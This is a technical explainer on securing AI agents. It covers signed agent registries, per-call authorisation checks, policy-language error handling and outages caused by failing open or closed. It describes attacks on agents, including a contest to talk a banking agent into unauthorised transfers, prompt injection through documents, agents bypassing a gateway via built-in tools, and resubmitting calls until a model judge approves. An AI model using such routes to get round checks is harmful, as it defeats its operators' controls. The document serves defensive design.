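A publisher signs a list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list has not changed since. If one key is enough, whoever steals it can publish lists. TUF therefore lets an organisation require several signatures, for example two from a set of three authorised keys, and divides the signing among four roles:

- **Root** states which keys count for every role, and how many must sign.
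- **Targets** states the length and hash of each file that clients may accept.
- **Snapshot** states the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine today's agent registry with last year's supplier list.
- **Timestamp** states which snapshot is the latest, and an automated process signs it again at short intervals.

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal, but it cannot be used to approve a registry. A thief could at most keep clients on an old registry until the other files expired. The specification recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline. If a company distributed its agent registry through TUF, the registry would be one of the files covered by the targets role's signature. TUF does not interpret the contents of those files, so the company would still have to write the strict parser.

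A threshold also affects what happens when keys go missing. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year and, separately, a 1% chance of loss. With a single key, the company faces a 1% risk of forgery and a 1% risk of being unable to sign. If it requires two signatures from three keys, an attacker must steal at least two, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The risk of losing two keys is the same. Requiring all three keys to sign would cut the risk of forgery to one in a million but raise the risk of being unable to sign to almost 3%. These figures assume that thefts and losses are independent, which is false if two of the keys are in the same safe.

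Programmers have made mistakes even in counting signatures. *CVE-2020-15093*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that a TUF library called tough counted copies of one valid signature towards the threshold, so a thief with one key could appear to have several. TUF's own reference implementation had the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes versions of another library, go-tuf, that accepted a threshold of zero from a misconfigured or compromised source, which let files pass the check without any valid signatures. The record listed no known exploitation in January 2026.

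Some of the protocols that agents use to find and describe one another have no such protection. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, does not cryptographically sign the "agent card" in which an agent describes itself. If a company automatically copied these cards into its signed agent registry, it would be signing claims that nobody had checked.

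### Version 39 arrives when version 42 is in force

Suppose version 42 of a company's agent registry is in force when a server sends a program version 39. Enough authorised people signed version 39 last month, it parses correctly, and it doesn't expire for another two weeks. But version 40 removed an agent that had been paying the wrong suppliers, so if the program accepts version 39, that agent can run again.

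An attacker can save a genuine list and send it again once it is outdated, without stealing a key. This is called a replay or rollback attack, though a server restored from a backup can also send an old list by accident. If a program that holds version 42 receives version 39, it discards the file, reports a possible rollback and continues with version 42. If it receives version 42 again, it has nothing to do and need not report an error. If the company wants to restore the contents of version 39, its staff must sign them again as version 43.

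TUF clients use several version checks to detect outdated files. If an attacker sends last month's complete set of files, the client rejects the old timestamp file. If the attacker combines today's timestamp and snapshot with last month's targets file, the targets file's version does not match the one listed in the snapshot. The client also checks that every targets file listed in the old snapshot still appears in the new one. So if a company gives its denylist a separate targets file, an attacker who has stolen the snapshot key cannot remove the denylist by omitting that file from a new snapshot.

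All of this depends on the client keeping a record of what it has accepted. TUF clients write each accepted file to permanent storage, because a program that lost its record of version 42 when it restarted would accept version 39. The agent must not be able to alter that record. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) lists several mistakes in tough, the library that had miscounted signatures. The library did not validate the version number of a new root file, and it could miss rollbacks when one role had delegated to another. It also stored a timestamp file that it had correctly rejected, which could prevent it from accepting valid updates later.

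An attacker can also exploit the version rule through what The Update Framework (TUF) calls a fast-forward attack, raising the version number so far above its current value that every later update looks like a rollback. For example, someone with enough stolen keys could publish version 2,000,000,000 of the registry, and the program would then reject the real version 43. Under TUF, the company recovers by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys. When clients detect the change in the root file, they delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and can accept lower version numbers again.

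### How long should a list last?

The version check does not help a machine that never receives version 43. In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls the machine's connection keeps sending version 42, which is genuine and no lower than the last version seen. A new machine is more exposed because it has not seen any version, so it will accept even version 39. An expiry date limits both problems.

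A longer list lifetime gives engineers more time to repair a broken signing service, but it also lets an attacker exploit an old list for longer. Let L be the lifetime of a list and r the interval between signings. An attacker can keep a machine using an old list for at most L after the list was last signed. If the signing service breaks down, engineers have at least L − r to repair it before lists start to expire, assuming that machines receive each list promptly. With hourly signing and a 24-hour lifetime, an attacker could keep a withdrawn agent running for up to a day, and engineers would have at least 23 hours for repairs. A two-hour lifetime would limit the attack to two hours but leave as little as one hour for repairs.

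TUF lets the registry's own signatures last for months and relies on an automated timestamp that expires quickly, so managers do not have to sign the registry every hour. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular timestamp signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as by far TUF's most controversial part, aimed at a fairly narrow threat. This objection is reasonable for a program that rarely needs an urgent update, but weaker for an agent registry, because its latest version may withdraw an agent.

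*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) found that A2A's cards rely only on ordinary web caching, while the NANDA AgentFacts format gives each network address an expiry time and adds revocation notices. Web caching rules set when software asks for a new copy, but do not prove that the copy it receives is recent. Claude Code asks intermediate servers not to return a stale copy of a company's settings, but a hostile server could ignore that request.

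A program also should not rely on an old list to determine how it fetches the new one. Claude Code stores a company's settings between sessions, but Anthropic says it does not apply some of them, such as server addresses and login credentials, until the server has confirmed them. Otherwise, a false address in the stored copy could redirect the request for the correct settings.

### A genuine list for the wrong system

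A company might have a test registry that gives every agent wide permissions. If the same people sign both the test and live registries with the same keys, a copy of the test registry could pass every other check on the live system. The signed text should therefore name the system it is for, and the program should compare that name with its own. Codex does something similar for individual users. According to *cloud-requirements*, the signature on its cached requirements covers the user's identity, so one employee can't use another's lighter restrictions.

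TUF gives each repository (a collection of files under one root) its own trusted keys. If two repositories offer different files under the same name, the application has to decide what that means. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) criticises TUF for having no way to identify a registry or establish which names it controls, and proposes that both the publisher and the registry sign each item. A company with one live registry can probably manage with separate keys and a name in the signed text, but the gap is more serious where agents use several registries.

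The server that delivers the file matters much less. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, which applies TUF to a set of programming tools, allows several mirrors (servers with copies of the same files) and notes that their addresses do not change what the client trusts.

### Replacing the root keys

An organisation has to replace root keys when their holders leave or somebody steals one, and a machine that was switched off for a year must still be able to update to the current keys. Under TUF, each new root file must be signed with both the old and the new keys. If version 1 sets a threshold of two signatures and version 2 sets a threshold of three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A machine that holds version 1 fetches version 2, then version 3, and so on, checking each against the one before, so the publisher has to keep every old root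 file available. The machine ignores expiry dates until it reaches the newest file, because the intermediate ones may have expired.

If attackers steal fewer root keys than the threshold, the organisation can remove those keys in the next root file. If they steal enough to meet it, someone has to deliver new root keys by another route. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". Losing too many keys is less dangerous, but nobody can then sign a replacement root file. Somebody has to install new keys on every machine by hand, and agents that depend on a fresh list will stop if this takes too long.

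### What the checks cannot establish

A list can pass all six checks and still be wrong. If the keyholders sign a list that mistakenly gives the invoice agent access to payroll, every program will enforce the mistake. The signatures show only that the keyholders approved the list, so its accuracy depends on how carefully they reviewed it.

The expiry check also relies on the machine's clock. If the clock is a month slow, the program will accept a list that expired three weeks ago. If it is a month fast, the program may reject a good list and stop every agent. TUF's specification leaves this as an open question, noting that many users seem to have incorrect clocks. It suggests that applications may need a mode for these users, though this would weaken the protection against freeze attacks. A program can catch some clock errors by storing the latest signing time it has accepted and treating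 the clock as wrong if it shows an earlier time. The version check still works when the clock is wrong because it doesn't use the clock.

Each check compares the list with something the program already trusts, and the first trusted item has to come from elsewhere. TUF clients come with their root keys, so the company has to trust whoever supplied the installer. In Claude Code, administrators can require the program to exit if it cannot fetch their settings, but a new machine has not yet received that instruction from the server. Anthropic therefore lets administrators install the instruction in advance through device-management software.

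Published accounts of Codex conflict. The source code describes it as failing closed, but according to OpenAI's guidance as of June 2026, Codex continues without the company's requirements if it has no valid cached copy and cannot fetch a new one. A company that relies on Codex refusing to run in that case should test it by starting Codex on a new machine with the connection to OpenAI's requirements service blocked.

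## How is each action checked, and what happens when the check itself fails?

Even a sound supplier list gives no protection until software checks payments against it. To check the stationery invoice, the decision point needs details of the agent, the tool, the arguments and the context. It should also have the identity of the clerk the agent is working for and the version of the rules in force. It can allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person, and the software signs a record of the decision.

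### The check as a function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes the check as a function:

authorise(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, arguments and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. Π is a policy pack, a versioned set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. The function returns a decision, D, and a signed log entry, L. It should have five properties:

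1. **Determinism:** the same inputs always give the same decision, so no AI model takes part.
2. **Completeness:** every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
3. **Failing closed:** if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or the rules are unavailable, the decision is to deny.
4. **Non-bypassability:** the tool cannot run unless the decision is to allow.
5. **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed log entry.

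For the invoice, the software first checks that the passport is active and covers payments. It then looks up the payment rules, and denies the call if there are none. Next, it checks that somebody has verified the identity behind the passport thoroughly enough for those rules. Each rule describes a reason to refuse, such as an amount above the limit, and the software denies the call if any rule matches. If none matches, it escalates the call when the passport requires approval, and otherwise allows it. The published implementation cannot yet escalate, so a company that wants a manager to approve large payments has to build that step into its own application.

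Uchibeke acknowledges that the check is impossible to bypass only if the agent framework, the ready-made code on which developers build an agent, runs it before every tool call. These steps do not ensure that the framework does so.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar function that also takes the system's state as an input. The same payment may be acceptable at nine o'clock but not at noon, if the agent has used up its daily budget by then. Version 1.0 of Uchibeke's design checks each call separately, so ten payments of £4,800 could each pass a £5,000 limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

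Faramesh also converts each request to a standard form before checking it, so that "prod" and "production" count as the same destination. It hashes the standard form to detect duplicates. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, none of them ran twice. But next month's stationery bill may have the same payee and amount as this month's, and Faramesh could treat it as a duplicate unless the invoice number is one of the arguments.

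Faramesh can defer an action until a person approves it. The approval changes the recorded state, and the software then runs the whole check again before the action can go ahead. This matters if the company removed the supplier from its list while the manager was deciding. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that when an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, it may receive a new single-use token for an approval it has already used. The software that issues the tokens therefore has to keep a permanent count of how often each approval has led to an action.

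Fatmi's log entry contains the hash of the action, the version of the rules, a digest of the system's state, the decision and the time. An auditor can use it to repeat an old decision, or to find out whether today's rules would have stopped a payment made last month. Uchibeke's system signs the decision before replying but writes the log entry afterwards, which saves about 9 milliseconds. A crash after the reply but before the log is written could leave a permitted payment with no entry.

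### A contest to mislead a banking agent

Uchibeke tested the check in a public contest. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the hardest of five levels. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions, including 2,419 denials. The easiest and hardest levels used the same model and checking software but different rules.

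| | Level 1, permissive rules | Level 5, restrictive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Denials | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At level 1, the model itself declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts. Nearly all the remaining attempts succeeded, because the rules allowed almost any transfer. (Seven of the successes date from before the check was fully connected, which is why they outnumber the permitted calls.)

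At level 5, the agent's passport gave it no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so a working check would have denied every transfer, honest or not. The zero at that level is therefore good evidence that talking to the model could not switch off the check, but it does not show that the rules can separate good payments from bad ones, which is what a company needs. Success rates for the three middle levels would be better evidence of that, but Uchibeke does not give them. By subtraction, those levels account for 1,940 decisions and 503 denials.

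Participants also chose their own levels, and most relied on persuasion rather than technical attacks. Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the system, acknowledges both limits.

The median check took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network latency. Fatmi measured about 2 milliseconds for Faramesh on a single developer's computer. Both delays are small compared with a tool call that takes a second or more.

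### Where the check runs

Fatmi describes four places to run Faramesh: inside the agent's own program, in a separate process on the same host (the machine the agent runs on), in a proxy that every request must pass through, or in a remote service. The rules give the same answers in all four, but Fatmi notes that the version inside the agent's program assumes nobody has tampered with the host. Anyone who takes control of the host can alter whatever else runs there. This makes the assumption a large one for an agent that can run commands on its host, because the agent may be able to edit the rules.

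*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) checks each action on a separate machine, a gateway for which the agent has no credentials. If the agent's host is compromised, it can send the gateway false requests but cannot change the rules, the users' keys or the log. By default, however, the gateway only replies "allow" or "deny", and the host makes the call itself. A compromised host could therefore ignore a refusal, or get approval for one payment and send another.

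| Where the check runs | Can a compromised host change the rules? | Can it ignore a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Yes | Yes |
| In another process on the same host | Yes, with enough control of the host | Yes, unless the tool demands proof of permission |
| On a separate machine that only replies | No | Yes, unless the tool demands proof of permission |
| On a separate machine that makes the call and holds the credentials | No | No |

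Faramesh's proof of permission is a signed token for one exact action, and the tool must reject any call without it. This works if the signing key and the tool are both out of the host's reach. Fatmi reports that tens of thousands of attempts to bypass it all failed. But the same tests give a "coverage" of 99.93%, defined as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid token. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 did run without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults that the test program introduced deliberately, but the two results remain hard to reconcile.

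The agent may also be able to act without going through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their built-in tools for files, commands and web access alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest: running a program that looks for overlapping tools, restricting the network so that the agent can reach only the gateway, and keeping passwords and keys only in the gateway. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that check web requests or operating-system processes, and so cover actions that a check on tool calls may miss.

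The gateway also checks who sent each request. Each user signs each message with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. A stranger in a shared channel therefore can't influence the decision by claiming to be the owner. Kodathala compared three designs on nine cases drawn from a study of misbehaving agents. The full design blocked all nine, rules about arguments alone blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. The five cases that the argument rules missed involved tools the owner could legitimately use, so blocking them required checking who sent the request. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two rival designs for this comparison, so it shows what signed messages add, not how the rival products perform.

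Signed messages do not help when misleading text arrives in a document that the genuine user asked the agent to read. In that case, only the rules about arguments can stop the payment. In a set of banking tests, a list of known payees blocked seven calls that would have benefited an attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%. Both models had resisted these attacks without the gateway, so in these tests the gateway made the agents less useful without reducing the number of successful attacks.

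### Three frameworks that leave the check to the developer

Many agents have no check of this kind unless somebody adds one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Shah and Kathrotia cite its finding that all three frameworks control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the arguments of each call by default.

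Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code, following a tool call from the model's output to its execution, to see whether any step compares the actual values with a set of rules and refuses the call if it cannot make that comparison. LangChain and LlamaIndex check that the named tool exists and can check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number also has the right form. Stripe's payment toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action and the key's permissions, but passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies.

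Mellafe Zuvic also used LangChain to run an unauthorised payout change in a simulated business. The default path carried out the change, but ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked it when the call had to pass through that program.

The audit covers three products at particular versions and does not cover whatever Stripe's own servers may check. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, and Mellafe Zuvic does not classify the frameworks' defaults as vulnerabilities. The practical lesson is that a developer who gives an agent a payment tool has to supply the rule about who may be paid.

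Adding a check can be harder than it looks. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback, which is code the framework runs when a tool starts, as a place where the check works. But Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value does not stop the tool. A callback might still stop it another way, such as by raising an error, so anyone who relies on one should confirm that a denied payment is not sent.

### What is an evaluation error?

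An ordinary denial occurs when a rule works and forbids a payment, whereas an evaluation error occurs when the software tries to apply the rules but cannot reach a result. The error may come from the request, the rules or the service that applies them, and each needs a different response.

| What went wrong | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The request is malformed | The amount is missing | Deny, and name the field to correct |
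| A rule cannot run | The supplier's record lacks a field that the rule needs | Deny, and alert whoever maintains the rule |
| No decision arrives | The decision point crashes or takes too long | Hold or deny, and alert the operators |

An agent that receives the same bare "denied" in all three cases may keep resubmitting a payload that no change can fix. Uchibeke's system returns a reason code and an explanation with each denial. Explanations could help an attacker, so Mellafe Zuvic gave ScopeGate's reasons to a model that was trying to bypass ScopeGate. None of the model's 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded, though the test ran for only 40 rounds. Kodathala's gateway sends each refusal as a protocol error so that the agent's software can't treat it as the tool's output.

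In Uchibeke's contest, 173 denials (about 7%) were evaluation errors, caused by missing fields, wrong types or incomplete context. Uchibeke suggests that participants sent malformed requests on purpose, but some may have been the model's mistakes, since participants talked to a model that wrote the calls.

The software denied all 173, but the published steps do not require it to. They deny a call when a rule's condition is true, but have no branch for a condition that the software cannot evaluate. The completeness property does not cover this case, because it applies only to valid inputs. A programmer who followed the steps exactly could write a check that moves on to the next rule after an error and eventually allows the call. ScopeGate's equivalent steps end with an instruction to deny on any error.

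That instruction does not catch a check that finishes normally with the wrong answer. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. Testing whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is greater than any number returns false, so the program let a NaN amount through without an error. Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found the fault. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit. The check now fails closed because, like an allowlist, it defines what is acceptable rather than what is not.

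### One broken rule in XACML and in Cedar

XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, gives evaluation errors a result of their own. A decision point returns one of four:

- **Permit**, if the rules allow the request;
- **Deny**, if they forbid it;
- **NotApplicable**, if no rule covers it;
- **Indeterminate**, if the decision point could not evaluate it, perhaps because a fact was missing or a rule contained a mistake.

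Several rules may cover one request, so XACML has combining algorithms that turn their results into one. Under "deny-overrides", one Deny overrides any number of Permits. If a rule that could have produced a Deny fails, the combined result is Indeterminate even when another rule permits the request. Under "permit-overrides", one Permit is enough. "Permit-unless-deny" returns Permit unless a rule produces a Deny, so it hides errors.

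The enforcement point then acts on the result. In XACML 3.0, a deny-biased enforcement point allows a request only if the decision is Permit and it can carry out any duties attached to that decision, such as notifying the account holder. A permit-biased one blocks a request only if the decision is Deny. The standard also describes a basic enforcement point but doesn't define how it should respond to Indeterminate, so a company that uses one has to decide that itself.

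Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, returns one of two decisions, Allow or Deny. It allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. If a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and reports the error alongside the decision.

Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay £4,800 to the stationery supplier. One rule permits the agent to pay approved suppliers up to £5,000. Another forbids payments to any account with a fraud hold. The bank put a fraud hold on this supplier's account yesterday, but a faulty import deleted the "fraud hold" field from the record.

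In XACML, the first rule returns Permit, and the second returns Indeterminate because it needs the missing field. The second rule might have forbidden the payment, so deny-overrides combines the two results into Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the payment. In Cedar, the "permit" rule matches, but the "forbid" rule produces an error and Cedar skips it. No remaining rule forbids the payment, so the decision is Allow. The response includes the error, but an enforcement point that reads only the decision sends the money.

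| Which rule fails | XACML, deny-overrides | XACML, permit-unless-deny | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that permits | Indeterminate, so blocked | Paid | Blocked |
| The one that forbids | Indeterminate, so blocked | Paid | Paid |

The middle two columns assume a deny-biased enforcement point. Cedar fails closed when a permission breaks and open when a prohibition breaks. Similarly, an allowlist fails closed and a denylist fails open when software treats them as empty.

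XACML's protection also depends on whether the rule's author marked a field as required. If so, a missing field causes an error. If not, XACML returns an empty set of values. The rule may then treat the account as having no hold and allow the payment.

Cedar's designers chose to skip broken rules mainly to keep services running. If any error led to a denial, one faulty rule could block every request it touched, including requests unrelated to its purpose. They also expected errors to be rare, because Cedar comes with a validator that checks the rules against a description of the data before deployment and catches most mistakes. Some errors can still occur afterwards, for example if a sum becomes too large for the computer to represent or a record does not exist. The argument is persuasive for a document-sharing service where thousands of customers write their own rules, but weaker for payments,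 where a prohibition is often the last control before the money leaves and a delay does little harm.

Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026) documents a product that uses Cedar to control access to agents and their tools but makes the opposite choice, denying the request if a "forbid" rule produces an error. The documentation warns that a carelessly written rule meant to block access to agents with an export-control tag would fail on every agent without a tag, and so block access to those agents too. Redpanda's validator rejects such a rule when somebody tries to save it.

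The usual repair is a guard, which checks that a field exists before reading it. The guard prevents the error, but the missing value is still unknown. If the fraud rule is "forbid the payment if the record has a fraud-hold field and the field is true", a record without the field passes in both Cedar and Redpanda's product. A safer rule forbids the payment unless the record contains a positive mark that the account is clear. Redpanda uses this form for a rule that stops anyone from reading an agent's details until someone has classified the agent as public. The positive mark is important there because the product omits any simple field whose value is false, so a false field looks the same as a missing one.

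A company that uses Cedar directly can also read the list of errors and refuse the request if a "forbid" policy appears in it. This takes a few lines of code in the enforcement point, which someone has to remember to write.

### The same choice as a setting

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets administrators attach outside checks called admission webhooks, which it consults before it creates or changes something, such as starting a new agent. Administrators use the `failurePolicy` setting to choose what happens if a webhook cannot be reached, returns an error or takes too long. Under `Fail`, Kubernetes rejects the request, and under `Ignore`, it continues as if the check did not exist. If the webhook answers and refuses, Kubernetes rejects the request under either setting.

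The trial version of this feature used "Ignore" by default, and the stable version, released in 2019, uses "Fail". The default time limit is ten seconds. Each webhook has its own setting, so a company could choose "Fail" for the check that an agent is in the registry and "Ignore" for one that adds a label for the accounts department. If a webhook set to "Fail" runs on the same Kubernetes system and crashes, that setting may prevent its replacement from starting, so administrators normally exempt the webhook's own programs from the check.

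### Fixed rules or a model as judge?

The software can check a proposed call against fixed rules or use a second AI model to judge whether the call looks acceptable. These two methods fail in different ways.

Fixed rules can't catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. They would let the agent pay an approved supplier £4,800 for paper that never arrived, or email confidential figures to a permitted address. A model that reads the whole exchange might notice either problem. Rules also depend on the facts they are given. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general rules to recordings of agents at work. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the recordings did not include approvals or times.

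A model judge can miss an unauthorised call that looks ordinary. Kodathala ran a content-safety model on eight attacks, and it flagged only four, because the others read like normal requests. That model was built to recognise harmful content, so a judge given the company's payment rules might do better, but it would still be reading text that an attacker may have written. Reliability also varies widely between models. When Kodathala gave the same attacks to 15 models acting as agents, the 14 that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused half.

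Shah and Kathrotia measured what models can add to fixed checks, though on a broader task than approving tool calls. They introduced faults, such as a lost instruction or a reused approval, into 120 agent runs. Fixed checks detected 110 of the faulty runs (91.7%). Adding model-based checks raised this to 118 (98.3%), with no false alarms in 120 normal runs. In the eight extra runs, a summary had reworded a user's instruction and lost its meaning, which software cannot detect by matching text. Shah and Kathrotia used artificial faults and tested their own system, but the result suggests using fixed checks for most faults and models for changes in meaning.

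They also describe a compromise in which a model extracts facts and fixed rules make the decision. A model might read the invoice and classify the purchase as stationery, and a rule would then determine whether the agent may buy stationery. An attacker who misleads the model can still change the extracted fact but not the rule. Storing the model's input and output lets an auditor find the mistake later.

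Judges are also much slower than rules. Kodathala's rules took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while calls to the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A ten-second limit would have cut off the slowest. An attacker may be able to cause a timeout by making the judge read a very long document, so allowing the action after a timeout repeats the browsers' mistake with revocation checks.

A timeout does less harm if the judge can only object to calls that the fixed rules already allow, because those rules still apply when the judge doesn't answer. The software can then let the agent read a public price list on the rules' permission alone, but hold a payment until the judge answers or a person decides. It should treat a garbled reply like a timeout, never as approval.

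Retries create a further problem, because a judge may give different answers to the same question. Suppose it wrongly approves a forbidden payment 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that submits the payment 20 times has a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of getting at least one approval. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, as long as the facts have not changed. Software that uses a judge should therefore remember a refusal and apply it to later requests for the same action, even if the agent has reworded them.

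## When is refusing or stopping the more dangerous choice?

If a company refuses every action it cannot check, one bad file may stop all its agents. Suppose 2,000 agents rely on the same registry and somebody publishes a damaged version. They could all stop within seconds, including any that answer urgent customer calls or help engineers repair the registry. The rule for weighing the harm of refusing a single request underestimates this harm because it counts each refusal separately.

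Stopping can also do harm when only one agent is involved. Refusing a job before it starts usually leaves things as they were, but halting it midway can leave them worse than if the agent had finished or never begun.

### Three outages that began with malformed data

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for the program that monitors its customers' Windows computers for attacks. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and when the program tried to check it, it read past the end of its data and crashed. Because part of the program runs in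 the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file after comparing the rules with the official definition, which listed 21 inputs. Nothing compared that definition with the inputs the program supplied. The company's 12 automated test cases also missed the fault because they all accepted any value in the 21st position.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many of the affected ones belonged to organisations that run critical services. About 99% of CrowdStrike's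 Windows sensors were online again ten days later. CrowdStrike added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its data, corrected the number of inputs, began releasing rule files in stages, and let customers choose when and where they receive them.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google Cloud against policies and usage quotas. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota check, releasing it region by region. The staged release did not expose a fault in the new code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with unintended blank fields then reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world, and customers' requests returned errors.

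The incident lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record from the outage monitor Pingoru. Google bypassed the quota check, which restored most regions within two hours. Recovery took much longer in one large region, where the policy database then became overloaded, according to *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a notice from TrustLayer, a Google customer. Google said that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault in testing. In its full incident report, Google also promised to isolate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open, so that the system could still serve requests when one check failed.

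Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to permissions in one of its databases caused a query to return duplicate rows, which went into a file that Cloudflare's software uses to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file normally described about 60 features of web traffic, and the software had a limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the new file exceeded the limit and the size check correctly returned an error, but the code that received the error had no instructions for handling it and crashed. Visitors saw error pages instead of the websites.

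Some customers were using an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away many real people. A default value can cause refusals even when the program that supplies it keeps running.

The system generated the file every five minutes, and at first some versions were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the failures began. All systems were working normally by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

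After a second outage in December, Cloudflare (2025) promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in the systems that handle traffic. If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software will log the error and fall back to a known good state, or let traffic through without a bot score. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

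Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog commentary, treats the choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. Cloudflare's preference for reliability is reasonable for a bot score, because the score is one protection among several and a few extra bots usually do less harm than an unreachable website. The same preference would be much harder to defend for a list of approved payees, which may be the last control before money leaves the account.

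### A crash is not a decision to refuse

In all three outages, software crashed rather than following a rule to refuse requests it could not check. CrowdStrike's program crashed along with the computer it was protecting. Service Control kept crashing before it could finish its check, and Cloudflare's newer software crashed after a check had worked. The outages are evidence against careless error handling and instant worldwide updates, and only indirectly against failing closed.

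Software that deliberately refuses a payment can give a reason, alert someone, and continue to handle other requests. After a crash, it may be unable to do any of these. For example, an agent system that crashes on a malformed supplier list could lose its log and its means of cancelling payments, even though neither depends on the list.

Deliberate refusal can still cause a long outage if the access-control list is wrong. In May 2021, faulty lists inside Google blocked some of its internal programs from systems they needed. Customers had intermittent errors and delays over 10 hours and 45 minutes, according to *Google Cloud CRITICAL*, an archived copy of Google's incident report. Better crash handling would not have helped, because the lists themselves denied access.

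During Cloudflare's November outage, most people who tried to log in through Access, its service for controlling entry to companies' internal applications, got an error page. None of them reached the application while the login check was failing, so the failure kept out legitimate staff as well as intruders. People who had already logged in could continue working. A similar arrangement for agents would let work that has already passed its checks continue for a short time while the system refuses new jobs.

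### When an agent stops halfway

Self-driving cars show why stopping may not be safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, explained in a post three days later that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

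Pausing for a few seconds to request confirmation is cautious when one car does it, but many cars pausing in traffic at the same time can block a road that ambulances need. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively.

Companies that send agents' difficult decisions to a person could face the same problem. Suppose reviewers can handle 10 requests a minute, and a faulty list causes agents to send 30. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes it holds 300 requests and the next one will wait half an hour. An approval step that works well for occasional exceptions can therefore bring work to a general halt when one fault sends every case to review.

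A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the opposite danger. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. It moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits.

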